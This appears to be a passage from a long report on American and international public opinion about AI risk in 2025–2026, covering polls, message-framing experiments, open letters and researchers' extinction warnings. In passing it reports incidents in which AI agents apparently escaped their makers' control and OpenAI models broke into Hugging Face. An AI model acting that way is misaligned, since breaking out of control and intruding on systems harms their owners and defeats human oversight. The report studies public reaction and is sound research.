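| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March to late September 2026 | 53% "more harm" in September, little changed |
| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? (Reuters) | August 2025 to early October 2026 | 62% of voters agreed in October, roughly the same |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (The Straits Times) | August to mid-September 2026 | Up from 36% to 39% |
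| What could cause human extinction? (Existential Risk Observatory) | December 2025 to August 2026 | Share naming AI up from 24% to 34% |

Quinnipiac's result is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 1,200 people in each survey, the margin of error for a change is around 5 points, so the incidents could have moved opinion by 3 or 4 points undetected. The question also matches the events poorly, because someone who learns that AI agents broke into a software company may not change her view of what AI will do to her own working day.

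The question about the future of humankind fits the events much better, and its samples were larger. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 sample of 4,446 adults from a randomly recruited panel, and the October 2026 survey included 3,526 registered voters. Samples of this size would probably have shown a change of more than about 3 points. Agents had escaped their makers' control by October 2026, yet voters were no more likely than a year earlier to say that AI could escape control and endanger humanity.

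Reuters compared voters in August 2025 with voters in October 2026 and found no real difference. GovTech's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity?* gives the August 2025 figure as 58%, but that is the share of all adults, so it isn't directly comparable with the 62% of registered voters from October 2026. The 61% in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) doesn't extend the flat trend back to 2023, because respondents were asked a different question, whether AI could threaten civilization.

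The result seems to have stayed flat because the question only let people agree or disagree, so it didn't record how strongly they felt. Someone who half-heartedly agreed in 2025 that AI might get out of control, and agreed with real alarm in October 2026, would count as agreeing both times. The two Reuters/Ipsos surveys do seem able to detect changes in opinion, since opposition to letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57% between them.

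The rise in the monthly series from 36% to 39% could be chance. The September sample of 1,277 had a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 4 points. Still, 39% was the highest figure since the series began in March. YouGov also described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline of its report on a September 18–21 survey.

Only the Observatory found a clear increase. The companies' September calls for a slowdown can't have caused it, because the Observatory had already published the 34% figure. The incidents could have caused it, but so could anything else that happened in the eight months between the two surveys.

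The Observatory's result is compatible with the one from Reuters because the Observatory's participants have to think of AI themselves, while Reuters suggests it to them. News about rogue agents could easily bring AI to mind, but it would not necessarily persuade people who had already rejected the idea when a pollster raised it. On this reading, the summer brought AI to mind for more people as a possible cause of extinction without much increasing the number who believe it could be one, as agenda-setting would predict. The evidence for this is a single sample of 300 volunteers, however, and another survey could overturn it.

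The effect of the September calls is even harder to judge. CBS News interviewed people on September 16–18 and Reuters/Ipsos finished a survey on September 20, so both were well timed to catch a reaction, but neither had asked the same questions the week before. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* gives 66% for March, from a separate survey. The two don't form a series, but the figures are close enough that it's hard to argue the calls persuaded many people who had been content with the pace.

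### Separating incidents, coverage and use

The public learned of the incidents through news coverage of AI, which was already growing. In June 2026, 79% of Americans told Ipsos that they were seeing more coverage of AI than six months earlier. The share who thought the coverage was mostly favorable had fallen from 44% to 38% in a year. If concern rose in August, the months of coverage before July may have contributed as much as the incidents did.

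Another possible cause is people's own experience with AI. Ipsos found that the share of Americans who often used AI tools rose from 17% in the fall of 2025 to 24% in 2026, while the share who never used them fell from 26% to 17%. Concern and use have grown together, but this alone doesn't show that people dislike AI more as they get to know it.

Comparisons between individuals suggest the opposite. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, found that the most frequent users had highly positive opinions of AI. Chapman University's April 2026 survey of American fears, reported in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, found that 46% of weekly AI users were afraid of AI harming politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Neither survey shows that use reduces fear, because people who already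 like AI are more likely to use it.

Even if use did reduce fear, its effect on the national figures would be tiny. Suppose that the 9% of Americans who stopped being non-users all took on the attitudes of Chapman's weekly users. The share of the public who feared AI's effect on politics would then fall by

0.09 × (55 − 46) ≈ 0.8 points.

No poll of ordinary size could detect that, and it is in the wrong direction to explain a rise. People also view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October ABC poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but The Pulse of NH reports that 49% thought it was bad for them personally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in a 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. Nearly half rated AI as highly risky for society, and 24% rated it as highly risky for themselves.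 Given these gaps, people's opinions of AI's effect on society are unlikely to come mainly from personal experience. Young adults may be an exception, because they use chatbots heavily and have also become more negative. According to Pew, they are as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as to think chatbots help it.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after an incident and ask how worried they are about AI, how often they use it and what they have heard about it. If worry rose mainly among people who had heard about the incident, while their use of AI stayed the same, that would suggest the incident was the cause. If it rose just as much among people who had missed the story, the cause would be something else, such as a general change in the tone of the news. Interviewing the same people also makes small changes easier to detect,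 because lasting differences between individuals cancel out.

Comparing incidents that received very different amounts of coverage would also help. If two incidents were about equally serious but only one made the front pages, and worry rose only after that one, the coverage would have mattered more than the facts. Researchers could also interview a few hundred people every day, so that some would answer just before a story broke and others just after. The two groups would differ only by chance, and little else would have time to change.

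Some existing surveys come close to this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same questions in February and March and again from June 16 to July 19, broken down by party, age and use of AI. The second wave is a good baseline because it ended at about the time the first incident became public. In the first wave, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country and 17% a positive one. A third wave would show how opinion changed after the incidents, but with about 1,300 people in each wave, it would only pick up changes of 5 points or more. Weekly polls could separate the effect of the incidents from that of the September calls. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 citizens on July 25–27, soon after the first disclosure, and polled Americans about AI again on September 18–21. Any question it asked in the same words both times would measure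 opinion before and after the calls, but only after the first disclosure.

### Whether concern after July still comes before harm

The July break-in was a small visible harm, but not the large-scale harm that makes advanced AI risk worth worrying about. Whether concern after the break-in counts as coming before visible harm therefore depends on which danger people are worried about.

In the October ABC poll, people who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems were describing something that had happened three months earlier. Those who saw a high risk of human extinction were worried about a harm that had not occurred, though the incidents may have influenced them as a warning.

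Surveys from before July are safer to use as evidence of foresight, because the incidents could not have influenced them. Pew's 52% is early enough, but it measures concern about AI in daily life, where people had already seen deepfakes and cloned voices, so it is little evidence of foresight. The Observatory's series is more relevant because it had already reached 24% in December 2025, before any AI system had publicly escaped its makers' control. Jain also found that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, in a survey that ended on June 3, 2026, before the incidents. A noticeable minority of Americans had connected AI with human extinction before there was any visible damage.

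The public may have reacted mildly to the incidents because it already expected something like them, or because people dismissed them, as Gwern predicted they would after a failure that did little harm. A survey could distinguish these explanations by asking people whether the incidents surprised them and whether they expect worse.

It is also unclear whether the concern will last. Polls through mid-October came within three months of the first disclosure and during a midterm campaign in which candidates were arguing about data centers and regulation. After ChatGPT's release, Gallup's harm figure took up to two years to fall by 9 points. Polls from 2027, when the election is over and the incidents are no longer news, would be a much better test.

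### Party, age and country

Americans' views of AI did not divide neatly by party for most of this period. In Pew's surveys from 2021 on, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the shares were about the same, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to a Pew text reprinted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Four months later, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans thought AI was highly risky for society.

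In most surveys from the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought it was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's September survey showed a similar gap in the share calling AI's risks very serious, with independents in between at 45%.

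One explanation is that people were following their party's leaders. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and opposed slowing down, which gave Republicans a reason to play down the danger and Democrats a reason to stress it. The timing fits, and Grace had suggested that concern might spread along political lines. But these surveys all asked different questions, so they can't show that the gap widened. Some of the gap already existed in March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about a technology ending the human race. CBS News also concluded in mid-September that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship or age. If Pew repeats its question in 2027, the results by party would show whether Democrats and Republicans, who were level in 2025, have moved apart.

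The parties differ mainly in degree on regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos survey, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules for AI.

The pattern by age has partly reversed. In Pew's 2021 survey, the oldest Americans were the most concerned and the youngest the least, with a gap of 12 points. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to 4 points. On questions about society as a whole, the young are now the most pessimistic. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30, 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over thought AI was bad for society. AP-NORC also found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than those over 60.

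Young people's greater pessimism about AI doesn't necessarily make them more supportive of regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation increased with age, education and income, but left–right ideology made no difference.

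They also showed people pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design isolates the effect of each feature and avoids agreement bias. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times the gap for either of the other two features.

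The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India place more weight on economic growth from technology. A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found a similar divide, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and people in Europe and North America more likely to feel nervous. The rising concern in American and Australian polls may therefore be a poor guide to opinion in the countries where most people live.

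## Experiments on how the risk is described

Polls can show that opinion has changed, but rarely why. Experiments are better at showing why because researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. The groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the text or from luck. Researchers have used experiments, along with some looser tests, to study two disputed questions about how to describe advanced AI risk: whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and whether such talk affects people at all.

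### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A few weeks later, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers such critics, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated. It did not rule out a catastrophe, but said the fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article also argues that people in rich countries who talk about extinction overlook harm that AI is already doing in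 poorer ones.

The critics' best argument is that attention and money given to extinction risk are not available for problems like biased hiring software and deepfakes. A newspaper has one front page, a legislative committee has a few days for hearings, and a foundation has a fixed budget. AI companies may also prefer a debate about distant dangers to a rule that binds them today.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalizes the argument that warnings about extinction distract from current harms, and questions its steps. Hype and investment grew alongside the warnings, but the paper considers it a simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from current harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves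 could distract from those harms. It also accepts that talk of extinction could do so if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down present harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the critics' claim that concerns ordinary readers. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content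 but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

| Effect of reading about existential risk on the rating of | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
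|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (P = 0.00) | | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 (P = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (P = 0.00) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 scale | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 scale | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

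A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, 69 tests would produce three or four P values below 0.05 by chance, on average, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upward. The table gives the adjusted values.

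Reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it. The effect was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not moving. In Study 1, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by about two-thirds as much, rather than distracting people from those harms. The control group had read nothing, so this increase may only mean that reading anything about AI reminds people of its dangers. Study 3 found a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

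In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would have less impact if they occurred, as the critics would predict, since a biased hiring program can look minor next to the end of humanity. The adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. Study 3, with more participants, found a small change in the other direction. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its result. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, more than chance easily explains. One difference in design is that people in Study 2 rated a single statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two estimates is a drop of about 0.15 points.

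The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, but they don't rule out a small one on a single measure. The article's title is more definite. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

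The experiments also provide little evidence about the critics' argument that attention is scarce. Participants could rate both dangers as serious, but an editor or a senator has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas journalists and legislators have heard about extinction for years.

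To test the rest of the claim, researchers would have to count news stories, hearings and grants before and after a burst of talk about extinction, and find a way to allow for the general growth of interest in AI. Single cases are weak evidence. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. This counts a little against the critics, but nobody knows what the order would have contained without the statement.

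### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that too few people are interested in extinction for it to distract anyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages. On each screen, they picked the message that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would do least.

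Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from giving everything a high rating, which is a common problem with ordinary scales. It's also easier than putting 18 messages in order. The number of times each message appeared was about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540.

The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score

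(1,200 − 700) / 3,540 ≈ +0.14.

Scores can range from −1 to +1. If people chose at random, each message would be chosen as best about 885 times and as worst about 885 times, and would score about zero. With this many answers, the sampling error on a score is about 0.02 or 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps between themes.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

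Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its average. Mental health did badly mostly because of one message, in which a speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Extinction might likewise have done better with a different one-line message, though Trippenbach and colleagues report that theme mattered more than style.

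A more serious limitation is that MaxDiff only measures how messages do against one another. Respondents pick one best and one worst message on every screen, so the scores must average zero whether the messages are all powerful or all useless. Suppose that 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 12 would sign after reading about jobs, and 8 would sign after reading about extinction. Both messages would increase signatures, but the extinction message would still score lower. The scores could look the same if 5 in 100 would sign whichever message they read. A campaigner with room for one message can therefore use the test to choose it, assuming that people know what would move them, but the test can't show that the extinction message fails to move anybody.

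People may also misjudge their own behavior. The same researchers ran focus groups in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the survey but lead few people to write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms and steer the resulting pressure toward rules that also cover catastrophic ones. For instance, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against loss of control. They acknowledge that such a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots. A present harm would then have drawn effort away from a future one, the reverse of the concern that future risks distract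 from present harms.

### Why extinction might leave people cold

The paper offers three psychological explanations for why talk of extinction has not mobilized people, but acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

One explanation, that people avoid thinking about their own death, fits the results poorly. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message that reminded them. But messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, and they did better than messages about extinction. When Trippenbach and colleagues discussed children with focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and children were one of the two strongest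 themes. The theory is also less secure than the paper implies. Many Labs 4, in which more than a dozen laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, did not reproduce the original finding.

A second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, which few people would guess. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will therefore find a takeover within a few years unrealistic. Psychologists have documented this bias extensively, even in educated people. But it affects beliefs about how soon a danger will arrive more than beliefs about whether it will, and most people can accept or reject a one-line message about extinction without any view of growth rates. If the explanation is right, people who see the growth worked out should respond more strongly to the same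 warning, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI.

The third explanation is that people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This fits the good results for messages about jobs. It fits the results for messages about children less well, because those came second even among people who had none. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people and found that they worried more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. When asked about their own lives, 36% reported low concern and 35% high. If personal relevance matters, it has to include relevance to other people whom the reader can picture.

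Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After* changed opinion because nuclear war was not an abstract threat in 1983. Viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many people still remembered the Second World War. But the studies Fiske reviewed found no change in policy preferences, so the film may not be an exception.

Another possible explanation is that many people find extinction from AI unlikely and pick messages they believe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential ones. Others may believe the warning but see nothing they could do about it. A campaigner would need to give the first group evidence and the second something to do. The Seismic test recorded which message people chose but not why, so its results can't distinguish between the two groups.

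### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, planned to measure behavior by randomly assigning people to read about different AI harms and seeing whether they would then sign a petition or join a campaign group. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the organization cautioned that messages that work in a survey may not work outside one.

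*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, summarizes the results of a March 2026 trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

This is stronger evidence than the Seismic test because people were randomly assigned what to read and some of them did more than answer questions. The two agree on extinction, but jobs did less well here than in the American survey, as the focus groups might suggest. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index was rescaled to give the best theme that score. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did far worse than environmental harm, not that it had almost no effect. The essay gives only the overall signing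 rate, not the rate among people who had read about extinction, which is the figure that matters here.

The essay also gets other findings wrong, or at least reports them differently than other papers do. It describes the third explanation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as the need for a story with a hero and a victim, but the paper's point is about personal experience. It also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's survey, among others, to show that such concern held steady at around 60%.

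Researchers in the British trial found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Slovic's work linked dread to a wish for strict regulation, so it is a little surprising that fear did not predict action too. One possible reason is that anger requires someone to blame. People can easily blame a company that wants to build a data center next to their town, or a chatbot maker whose product harmed a child. They have no one to blame for extinction yet, because it has not happened.

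The essay argues that the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its biggest protest ever in London in February 2026, and about 300 people attended. Around the same time, a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes a minute, compared with a day for marching in London, and the town's residents had a local decision they could realistically change.

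### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a very different result. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On March 11, 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

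Before and after the event, attendees estimated in an anonymous survey the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and the median estimate among the 89 who answered both times rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value. The median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", a rise of 20 points that could happen even if only a few people near the middle changed their answers. The mean rose 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

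| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

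The audience was also very unusual, since it included only people interested enough to spend an evening on the subject. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results from the 89 who answered both would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

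There was no control group either. Random changes of mind would have moved about as many people down as up, so chance doesn't explain the 29 to 6 split. Politeness might explain part of it, since people had just listened for an hour to a speaker whose view was obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that the answers were anonymous. To separate the argument's effect from politeness, they could have surveyed half the audience only before the talk and half only after it, or sent everyone the questions again a month later.

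Wilson found a shift in the same direction with a briefer intervention, in a pilot study he described on the Effective Altruism Forum. After reading one three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. Like the Harvard participants, they had just been given one side's strongest case, and their answers may reflect a wish to say what was expected.

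### Who gives the warning, and what they can point to

All of these studies took place before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One set of tests continued through the weeks when the details came out. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script in favor of AI safety rules and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

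The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make the case for taking catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and people who might earlier have called the danger far-fetched now took it seriously. Several compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

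This goes against Gwern's expectation that an incident without much damage will look feeble. It also suggests another reason why national polls moved so little over the summer. Many people may not have heard of the break-in, or may have seen a headline without learning what happened, rather than having expected it or dismissed it.

The tests are weak evidence of how much difference the story made. Focus groups are small, and no group in August heard the old script for comparison. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had convinced few users, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. News coverage between the two rounds could also have affected people's responses.

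The difference between liberals and conservatives in July is the closest thing here to evidence about partisan cues, which are signals about which side a view belongs to. It doesn't show whether conservatives distrusted the three men, technology companies in general or warnings of catastrophe. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a Republican, a Democrat, an executive or nobody in particular. The president was calling the warnings a hoax by the autumn, so the test could easily give a different result than it would have a year earlier.

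Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, such as tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This may be the most useful finding for campaigners because, if it holds for the wider public, they can win support for some safety rules without first persuading anyone that AI might end humanity. Conservatives preferred the specific policies to "more regulation".

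### Why the results seem to conflict

The Seismic test and the Harvard survey measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues compared several messages to see which moves people most, while Kestin and Soares measured how far people moved from where they had started. Extinction can be the weakest of six themes and still change minds, particularly when someone has an hour to explain it. The cleanest evidence on this comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who were studying something else but had a large sample and a control group. In their study, five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which suggests that talk of extinction modestly changes what people believe.

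The evidence on whether the description changes what people do is mostly discouraging. The Harvard experiment didn't ask participants to do anything, and the Seismic test only asked people what would make them act. The British trial included a real action, signing a petition at the end of the survey, and the extinction message came last, even though signing is one of the easiest political acts.

The country may also matter. Jobs came first in the American test, but Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) found that in Britain worries about safety had overtaken worries about job losses. The date may matter too. In October 2025 and March 2026, a campaigner who warned about loss of control had to describe something that hadn't happened. By late August 2026 a campaigner could describe a real break-in, and the participants in Engagious' second round reacted to it in a way they had not reacted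 to three executives. If somebody repeated the Seismic test now with a message about the break-in, extinction might still finish last, but the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that it would.

How long any of these effects last is mostly unknown. The Harvard audience answered again the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI's risks in the same session as they read the headlines. Research on political advertising suggests the effects may be brief. In 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when a Texas governor's television advertisements ran in each part of the state, and found strong but short-lived effects on voters. *The Day After* kept nuclear war on people's minds for several weeks. A few headlines about AI probably have a shorter effect than that, unless events keep producing new ones.

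## What experts say and what the news media pass on

Outside the framing experiments, where participants read messages written by researchers, most people who hear that AI might end humanity hear it from a news story about somebody else's warning. Scientists and executives give these warnings in open letters, surveys and social media posts, and reporters choose which parts to repeat. What the public hears therefore depends on who speaks up, what surveys ask and what fits in a headline.

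### Five open letters

| Date | Request | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on making AI safe and beneficial | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and over 150 others at first | Musk gave $10 million for research grants |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio | No company paused |
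| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of experts, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Britain held a summit on AI safety that November |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon | No ban |
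| July 2026 | US government help in preparing to slow AI development | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The 2015 letter won broad support partly because its demands were modest. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute circulated it to find common ground between researchers who feared an existential risk and others, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided news coverage was harming the field's reputation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which committed them to nothing. They did not sign the letters calling for a pause or a ban. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company within months.

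The employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" also don't ask anyone to slow down now. They ask the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers wanted an international framework because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signers and calls the letter the most important open letter in years.

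It is hard to show that any of these letters changed policy. Britain's summit came after the May 2023 statement, which the prime minister had said his government was looking at "very carefully", but it also came after ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. The letters may have mattered more to other researchers. According to the text published with the 2023 statement, people found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier. Grace described this process, in which each cautious remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Most of the famous signers in 2015 worked outside the AI companies, but by 2026 company co-founders and chief scientists were signing.

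### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24.1 million views two days later, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Other researchers backed him, and several gave estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul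 Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, gave no figure, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

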